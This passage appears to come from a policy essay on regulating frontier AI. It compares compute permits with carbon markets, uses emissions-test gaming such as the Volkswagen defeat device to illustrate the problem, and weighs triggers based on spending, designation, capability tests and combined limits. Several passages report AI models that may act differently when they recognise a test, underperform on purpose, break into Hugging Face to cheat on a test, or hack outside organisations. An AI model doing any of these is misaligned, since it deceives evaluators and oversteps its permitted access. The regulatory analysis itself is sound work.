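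It could also repeat the HFC-23 problem. If b is more than four times a, the real cost of an operation is negative for the efficient company in the table, so the company can make money by running useless computations to earn permits. This is most plausible on chips that would otherwise sit idle, because an extra operation on them costs little more than the electricity. A steelmaker has less opportunity to do this because it must make steel and usually find a buyer for it.

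The regulator could base permits on a year that preceded the scheme's announcement. This would remove this incentive, but it would favour established companies over the newcomers that the paper wants to help. The regulator could instead count something customers pay for, such as answers, but companies might then split long answers into several short ones.

If the scheme is limited to customer use, a company could also evade it by recording some customer work as research. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation use much the same hardware and operations as serving customers.

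Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away to discourage what they call "AI leakage", the movement of companies to countries without a cap. Free permits should help, but computing can move more easily than electricity generation. A power plant outside the north-eastern states needs a transmission line to sell electricity there, while a data centre on another continent can send a user an answer within seconds.

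Even if nobody cheated, a scheme might not reduce carbon emissions in Europe. Power plants there are already under the EU's carbon cap, so if data centres used less electricity, the plants would need fewer carbon permits and could sell the rest to other polluters. The European reserve would cancel some of the spare permits, but the others would let emissions rise elsewhere, which is known as the waterbed effect. An energy cap on data centres would have the same problem.

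### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal targets safety more directly. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier on the number of training permits each developer needs. For example, a developer with strong safeguards might need 0.5 permits per unit of compute, and a careless one 1.5.

The regulator would first have to decide how many permits to issue. Europe's permit price collapsed after an error of about 4%, and AI regulators could easily make a much larger one. Outsiders seem to have overestimated the compute behind many of Anthropic's models, so permits based on their estimates might have been worthless from the start. A sensible scheme would avoid the EU's mistake by collecting verified figures for a year or two before issuing any permits.

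The waterbed effect would be particularly unwelcome here. If a laboratory cancels a training run because it considers the model too dangerous, it can sell its unused permits to a less cautious rival. It could destroy them instead, but it would then give up the income from selling them as well as the model.

The multiplier also means total compute has no fixed limit. With 100 permits, developers can use 100 units of compute if every multiplier is 1, and 200 units if evaluators lower them all to 0.5. The increase is reasonable if safeguards have really halved the risk of each unit, but if developers have only learned to score better on evaluations, compute doubles while the risk per unit stays the same.

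Developers would have a financial incentive to seek lower risk multipliers. At an invented price of $200,000 per 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need $20 million of permits at a multiplier of 1. Lowering the multiplier to 0.7 would save $6 million. Before training, evaluators would also have to judge a developer by its earlier models and its promises. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, the most lenient would probably get the most business. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude from Joint Implementation that supervision by the host country alone is not enough, since countries can profit from approving weak projects. A government that wants its own AI companies to win could similarly be tempted to approve multipliers that are too low.

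Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, and compares measuring compute to measuring carbon at a smokestack. But cloud companies' chip-hour records don't separate one training run from a customer's other work. Random audits also require much higher fines than continuous monitoring. If an audit catches one violation in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the permit price to make cheating unprofitable, and a start-up might go bankrupt before it could pay.

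The market would also be small. The sulphur dioxide programme covered about 3,200 generating units, but only a handful of companies train the largest models. A rich company could keep a rival from training by buying more permits than it needed itself, so the regulator would probably have to limit how many each company could hold.

Some of the troubles in Europe's carbon market would be easier to avoid in a market for compute permits. Governments already know how to prevent the tax fraud, and a register with few users should be easier to secure against theft. But it would matter who used a stolen compute permit, which it doesn't with carbon, because the permit could help a developer that no evaluator would have approved.

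### Capping a harm and capping a proxy

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a cap on tonnes directly limits the harm. A ton of sulphur dioxide does more damage when it is emitted upwind of a large city, and officials worried that trading would concentrate the pollution in a few places. Schmalensee and Stavins report that this did not happen to any significant extent.

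Christoph acknowledges that "Compute is not harm", and this difference affects more than the accuracy of the measurement. One can write the total harm as

harm = units allowed × harm per unit.

A carbon cap limits the tonnes emitted, and the effect of each tonne stays nearly constant. In AI, better algorithms keep increasing the effective training that each unit of computing provides. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same number of permits will allow 216 times as much effective training after three years. To offset this, the regulator would have to cut the number of permits by 83% every year. By comparison, the sulphur dioxide programme took about two decades to halve emissions from their 1980 level.

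Trading can speed up gains in efficiency. When sulphur dioxide permits had a price, engineers looked for cheaper ways to remove sulphur from smoke, and any success made the cap easier to meet without allowing more pollution. A price on compute would encourage researchers to get more capability out of each operation, but their methods would increase the capability each permit allows and also help developers outside the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek's work under export controls as evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. That supports their case for saving energy, but counts against using compute permits to slow dangerous capabilities.

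Total computing is also a poorer measure of harm than total emissions. Ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP need as many permits as one run of 10^27. If the main danger comes from the most capable model, the single large run is worse, and trading makes it more likely because the company with the most ambitious plans will often bid the most. Letting companies save permits, which encouraged early cuts in sulphur dioxide, would let a laboratory build up enough for one very large run.

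A regulator could prevent this with a separate cap on the size of each training run. That cap would be the main limit on the most capable models, and trading would mainly determine which companies could train the smaller ones.

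## How emissions tests and air monitors were gamed

The sulphur dioxide market relied on continuous monitors in the smokestacks. Many other pollution rules rely on occasional measurements, such as a laboratory test before a car goes on sale or an air sample every few days. Researchers have checked several of these measurements against independent ones, so there are good figures for how much gaming took place.

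### Official and real-road figures in Europe

In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The official emissions figures then fell by about 3% a year, up from about 1% before. These figures came from a laboratory test in which each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers.

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The records came from company fuel cards, drivers' online logs, magazine road tests and similar sources. The report, from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, defines the gap as

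gap = (real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions.

The gap between official and on-road emissions grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. The official average fell by 30% over that period, from 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adding the gap back gives 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%, so nearly two-thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

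Most of the gap came from choices that the test rules allowed. Before the laboratory test, the manufacturer let the car coast on a track and recorded how quickly it slowed. The laboratory rollers then reproduced that resistance. A manufacturer could lower it by choosing favourable tyres and a smooth track, and independent testers found higher resistance than manufacturers had reported. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that the track test explains more than a third of the gap and that tolerances in the laboratory explain more than half. For example, a car could start the test with a fully charged battery, and the manufacturer could declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one.

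The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer launched or redesigned a model and had a new test to prepare for. This points to gaming, but some of the growth had other causes. For instance, nearly all new cars now have air conditioning, which stays off during the test.

The EU began phasing in a more realistic test in September 2017, and has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. According to the European Commission, national authorities must also test cars already in use against their official values. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, the gap between real-world and official values was 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Drivers' own logs suggest a gap of 11% to 12% under the new test, compared with a peak of about 37% under the old one.

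The new test works badly for plug-in hybrids. Official figures assume that people drive these cars on electricity much more than they do, and by 2023 real emissions were about five times the official value. A manufacturer can therefore lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids. Official emissions from new cars, excluding zero-emission models, fell 16% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell only 1%. They want the EU to tighten a manufacturer's future targets if the gap between its official and real emissions grows, which would remove the reward for gaming. EU law already requires the Commission to study such a mechanism.

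The nearest equivalent in AI is the European count of training compute, which also gives developers some legal leeway. Nobody has measured how many of them use it.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

The ICCT also commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars, drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California, and had two of them tested in the state regulator's laboratory (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

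| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

Cars A and B passed easily in the laboratory. Cold engines couldn't explain their higher emissions on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less.

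Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the findings led state and federal regulators to investigate. The regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device".

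Volkswagen's device was software that recognised an official test and turned the emission controls fully on only while the test lasted. A test is easy to recognise, because the car follows a standard pattern of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software. Some emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

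European carmakers had mostly used leeway that the carbon dioxide test allowed, but Volkswagen broke the law. Its method was also harder to detect, because repeating the standard laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. A week after the scandal broke, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test would cause regulators a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.2 may have done this in Anthropic's audit, but no developer is known to have built a model to deceive a regulator's test.

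### Japan's weight steps

Some rules set different limits for different products. In Japan, a car's fuel-economy target falls in steps as its weight rises. Under the standard in force until 2010, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 km per litre for a car at 1,520 kg. A manufacturer could therefore get an easier target by adding a few kilograms.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on every car version sold between 2001 and 2013 to measure how often manufacturers did this. Their method estimates how many cars would have been at each weight without the steps:

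1. Count the versions in each 10 kg band of weight.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bands where the target changes.
3. Subtract the curve's value from the real count in each of those bands. The difference is the excess.
4. Assume that the extra cars came from lighter weights. Raise the curve there until its total matches the real number of cars, then recalculate the excess.

The table gives three of the results for 2001 to 2008, with the counts calculated from the excesses and ratios that Ito and Sallee report.

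| Weight where the target loosens | Target below and above (km/litre) | Versions expected | Versions found | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 and 16 | 62 | 149 | 104 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13 and 10.5 | 104 | 389 | 115 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 17 | 144 | 121 kg |

When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps. A cluster alone doesn't prove gaming, because manufacturers might favour certain weights for other reasons, but the move is hard to explain any other way.

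Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of versions heavier, by an average of 110 kg. A rule meant to save fuel thus led to heavier cars, which use more fuel and are more dangerous to people outside them. If the affected versions made up 10% of sales, the added weight would cause about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would remove the clusters and make the gaming harder to see, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to add weight, since every extra kilogram would loosen the target a little. Ito and Sallee's simulations favour one flat standard for all cars, with manufacturers free to trade credits. Without trading, a flat standard would be very expensive for makers of heavy cars, and varying the target by weight reduces that cost.

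The density limit on exported AI chips similarly rewarded Nvidia for using more silicon in the H20. The bunching method would be much less useful for training compute, even if regulators had figures from developers below the threshold. Ito and Sallee had data on more than 1,000 car versions a year, but only tens of AI models are near 10^25 FLOP. If a regulator expected two models in a narrow band below the threshold, chance alone would produce five or more about one time in 20.

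### American air monitors that ran every sixth day

The US government sets limits on fine particles in the air and penalises counties that exceed them. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day. A site on that schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the calendar in advance, so anyone can look up which days will be sampled.

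Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on monitored days with the five unmonitored days between them. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when recent air had been clean.

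Even the average difference can change whether a county passes. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite figures, a county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms would record about 14.9 and pass.

Several checks support Zou's explanation. The pattern did not appear around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors on the six-day schedule for pollutants without a legal limit. When the government closed a six-day site, the pattern there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on those days rather than moving them to other days.

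Local governments probably helped to coordinate the cuts. When the air is bad, they can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large differences between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and can shift production between days.

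Sampling every third day reduced the difference to less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing the days at random might not prevent gaming, because staff have to change filters by hand and a local government that knew the schedule could still pass it on. Zou therefore prefers continuous monitors.

Even air monitors need protection from whoever runs them. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors tended to stop recording when local governments forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

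For AI, the closest parallel is the "periodic" inspection in the proposed Chip Security Act, which a smuggler could prepare for.

### Chinese cities and their own readings

Until about 2012, Chinese cities reported their own air quality, and the national government judged them partly by their number of "blue sky days", when a pollution index was 100 or lower. Ghanem and Zhang found in 2014 that readings bunched at this cut-off, according to a summary in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. The bunching suggested that officials were altering the figures, but it couldn't show how much pollution they had left out overall.

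The switch to automatic monitors gave a better estimate of under-reporting. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, compared readings from just before and just after the day each city's monitoring became automatic. Air quality should not change suddenly on that day, so any jump reveals earlier under-reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of small particles (PM10) rose 35% at once and stayed higher.

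Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the monitors were automated, so the false figures had probably left people less protected than they wanted to be.

But automation did not end the problem. Private firms operate the new monitors, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that cities began giving other contracts to the firms that ran their monitors. Pollution readings dropped around the time a city signed such a contract. The reform led to more of these contracts where officials could still win promotion, but had no effect where they were 58 or older.

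AI developers also report their own training compute, but no regulator has introduced automatic measurement, so researchers have no equivalent of the 35% jump to study. Illinois's audit rule carries a risk similar to that of the Chinese contracts, because large developers will hire their own auditors.

### What the remedies share

Ito and Sallee propose changing the rule itself. Under the remaining remedies, someone other than the regulated party measures the actual outcome, rather than performance in a special test, and does so continuously or at times that party cannot predict.

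Few real systems measure the right thing, measure it all the time, and keep the measurement independent of those being regulated. Europe's fuel meters record a car's consumption on the road throughout its life, so there is no test day to prepare for. But manufacturers collect much of the data and pass it to the Commission, so independent checks on the meters are important. China's automatic monitors measured the right thing all the time, but cities still influenced the firms that ran them.

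An AI regulator could copy the first two features by visiting data centres without warning and getting chip-hour records from cloud companies instead of developers. The third is much harder, because even a perfect meter of training compute would measure only a proxy. The harms that worry governments most may also happen rarely or only once, so a regulator can't sample them the way emissions regulators sample exhaust gas.

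The closest equivalent to a road test would be independent testers using ordinary customer accounts at random times. A developer couldn't prepare a special version for them, and there would be fewer signs of a test for the model to detect. This could cost as little as the work that exposed Volkswagen, but it would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face hack.

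## Rules that use several triggers instead of one

Europe now checks a car's official emissions against its fuel meter, so it no longer relies on laboratory results alone. AI rules could also use more than one measure. Regulators could cover whole companies instead of models, weigh several criteria case by case, test what models can do, or combine two numerical limits.

### Regulating the company

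In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers, whichever models they build. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing general-purpose AI, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

With a spending trigger, nobody has to decide whether repeated computation counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or when training ends if a model keeps learning while people use it. Regulating the company also covers dangers that no single model creates. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own a skilled autonomous agent that is poor at biology and a weaker model that is good at it, which would be dangerous together. And if a company reports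 regularly on everything it is building, nobody has to decide how much a model must change before it counts as new.

The obvious way to evade the rule is to divide the spending among affiliates, so a company that spends $1.6 billion could move half of it to a sister company. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with this. Banking regulators look at who controls a company, and labour law has a test for whether several companies really operate as one. California's law already adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. The United States has only five to ten companies at the frontier, so a sham split would be easy to notice.

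A real spin-off is harder to deal with. If the owners split a laboratory into two independent companies that each spend $0.8 billion, a test of common control may not link them, and they can still license models to each other. But breaking up a research team is a drastic way to avoid paperwork. A company could more easily record some of its model development as product engineering. The sample text depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work, which doesn't match any standard line in company accounts.

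A bigger gap is that the $1 billion limit can miss small, efficient developers. At Heim and Koessler's price for rented chips, that sum pays for 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a start-up could complete one and stay far below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer.

They also expect a company trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. That is probably right if the aim is to identify the leading laboratories, because that group changes slowly. But a fixed budget is a worse guide to what a company can build than a fixed amount of compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and a dollar buys 39% more computing each year, the same budget buys 8.3 times as much effective training as the year before, and about 580 times as much after three years.

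The paper doesn't discuss foreign developers. An American regulator would struggle to audit the research budget of a Chinese company whose models Americans can download. The EU makes access to its market conditional on following its rules. These cover foreign providers that supply European customers, and the EU's AI Office can order a model's withdrawal, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). A foreign company can avoid the rules by staying out of the EU market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in the EU and UK or not at all, though regulation may not be the reason. Europeans would also still be exposed to attacks on their computers by a model run from abroad, even if it was never released in the EU.

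A company trigger leaves small developers alone and makes the rule harder for the largest laboratories to evade, because shrinking a single training run no longer helps them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a compromise in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. California's law already does some of this.

### The EU's power to designate a model

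The European Commission can impose the systemic-risk duties on a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. An annex to the AI Act lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission also says in its published answers about AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there, but the Commission weighs this alongside the other criteria.

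The number of users a model has indicates a different kind of danger than its compute does. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a chatbot that leans slightly against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. Each conversation matters little, but millions of them could shift public opinion, even if the model is far from the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already but are unlikely to be catastrophic. By contrast, a model that is good at hacking could be dangerous with only a few users.

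Providers can also game user counts. A provider could sell through a cloud company, so that customers register there instead, or publish the model for anyone to download. Röttger and colleagues would make larger providers report monthly users, both on their own websites and through the APIs that other companies' software uses.

*Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. To contest the presumption for a model above 10^25 FLOP, a provider must show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception.

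No designation or successful challenge to the presumption appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission also seems not to have published the list of models with systemic risk that the article requires. It may have settled some cases privately, and it has started to use its other powers. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

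Designation depends on officials' judgement, so a developer can't aim just below a fixed limit and has much less reason to trim a training run. The developer instead has a reason to lobby those officials or avoid their attention. Designation is also less predictable than a compute threshold.

### Triggers based on tests

A law could instead apply to any model that performs well enough on tests. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, proposes using principal component analysis to combine scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models. Those numbers would show which models are among the most advanced. Another study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding tests for specific dangers, such as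 help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A capability trigger handles substitution better than any other measure. A developer that distils a stronger model or finds a better training method uses less compute, but its model's test score doesn't fall. The trigger would probably cover the frontier Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The results come late, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the dangers may first appear. They also warn that a law that applies only once a developer finds something dangerous gives the developer a reason not to look.

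Scores also depend on the testers' effort, including how many tokens they let a model use. The smaller models in Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 comparison reached 70% on a science test only by using far more tokens. If the legal limit were 70%, these models would score below it when testers allowed only short answers, even though they could reach it with more tokens.

Chance also affects results near the limit. Suppose a model can answer 72% of questions of a certain kind. On a test of 200 such questions, it has about a one in four chance of scoring below 70%. If its developer runs three tests with fresh questions and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to more than half.

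Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would leave companies free to make them but let outsiders see what they chose.

A model can also distort its own test results. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to Stan. If nobody had noticed, their score might have partly reflected stolen information. A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, so a regulator can't safely assume that a low score means a model is incapable. Claude Fable 5.2 was aware of Anthropic's audit, although this doesn't prove that it was hiding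 anything, and the audit measured behaviour rather than ability.

A capability trigger gives developers a reason to game the test instead of the training run. That is an improvement if the regulator, rather than the developer, runs the test.

### Joining two limits

A law with two limits can apply to developers that cross either one, or only to those that cross both. The table uses invented developers, a compute limit of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue limit of $500 million.

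| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Covered under "either" | Covered under "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Yes | No |
| Supermarket chain with a small model | 10^22 | $30 billion | Yes | No |
| Small biology company | 10^24 | $2 million | No | No |

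A rule that applies to any company above either a compute threshold or a revenue threshold covers a supermarket with high revenue for no good reason. A rule that requires both, as the American state laws do for their heavier duties, misses a start-up with little revenue and a laboratory efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. Neither rule covers a biology company below both thresholds, even if its model is dangerous.

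The two versions also differ in how much it costs to evade them. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and expects revenue of $520 million. Trimming the run to the limit costs it $1.3 million, as in the earlier example. Assume that delaying $20 million of sales until the next year would cost it $4 million. In general, if a and b are the costs of getting under each limit,

cost of evading "both" = the smaller of a and b,

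cost of evading "either" = a + b.

In this example, evading the "both" rule costs $1.3 million and evading the "either" rule costs $5.3 million. If compliance costs $5 million, the company evades the "both" rule but complies with the "either" rule. It would have evaded each limit if that limit had been the only one.

American chip controls show the same difference. The 2022 rule was a "both" rule, which covered only chips that exceeded its limits on calculating speed and on the speed of links between chips. Nvidia escaped it just by slowing the links. The 2023 rule was an "either" rule, and Nvidia had to remove most of the H20's calculating speed to escape it. An "either" rule forces a company to stay under every limit, but it doesn't restrict features it leaves out, such as the H20's memory bandwidth.

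The same trade-off applies to honest mistakes. Suppose each of two limits misses 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly catches 5% of harmless ones, and the errors are unrelated. An "either" rule misses only 4% of dangerous developers (0.2 × 0.2) but catches nearly 10% of harmless ones. A "both" rule misses 36% and catches 0.25%. In reality, companies with more revenue tend to train larger models, so the two rules would differ less.

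An "either" rule therefore suits light duties, such as reporting or testing, where a false alarm does little harm. A ban or an expensive safeguard needs stronger evidence. Replacing the revenue limit with Ball and Ramakrishnan's research-budget limit would also help, because an "either" rule would then exclude the supermarket and probably still cover the efficient laboratory.

### A cheap first stage and a costly second one

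*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities. Without a threshold, every developer would have to pay for these tests, including thousands whose models are very unlikely to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford them.

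This design also addresses developers' incentive not to look for danger, because they must test any model above the threshold, whatever they expect to find.

Transformer assumes that the most capable models are also trained with the most compute, so a threshold could rise over time and still catch them. Anthropic's 2026 disclosure weakens that assumption. Transformer does suggest also covering models that are about as capable as those above the threshold, although it calls this "a bit of a fudge".

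Ordinary benchmarks are cheap, which helps make the idea practical. The earlier estimate for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP was about 0.1 cents an answer, so all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would take roughly 20 cents of chip time, or $2 if inference were ten times less efficient. Tests for skills such as weapon design and hacking are expensive because they need specialists. A small developer could run the benchmarks first and pay for these tests only if its model scored near the frontier. The developer could still lower the model's score on purpose, so the regulator would need to repeat some of the benchmarks itself.

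**Staff.** The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect. If a thorough evaluation took three people two months, the unit could complete 72 a year if it did nothing else. That might be enough for the models now above 10^25 FLOP, but probably not if developers update them often or the Commission lowers the threshold. California is less prepared. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

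Evaluators need to test a model with its safeguards switched off and with enough computing power for it to produce long answers. They also need the developer's test records, including results it chose not to publish, and access to versions that only its employees use. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Such teams might hear about problems sooner. Yicai quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

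A regulator needs the legal power to act on what its evaluators find. Stan and Martino Lena report that the Commission can request corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market. It is less clear how far these powers reach before release, though Andrš argues that the Act may cover in-house models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If it doesn't, the Commission may be unable to intervene while a developer is still testing its most capable model.
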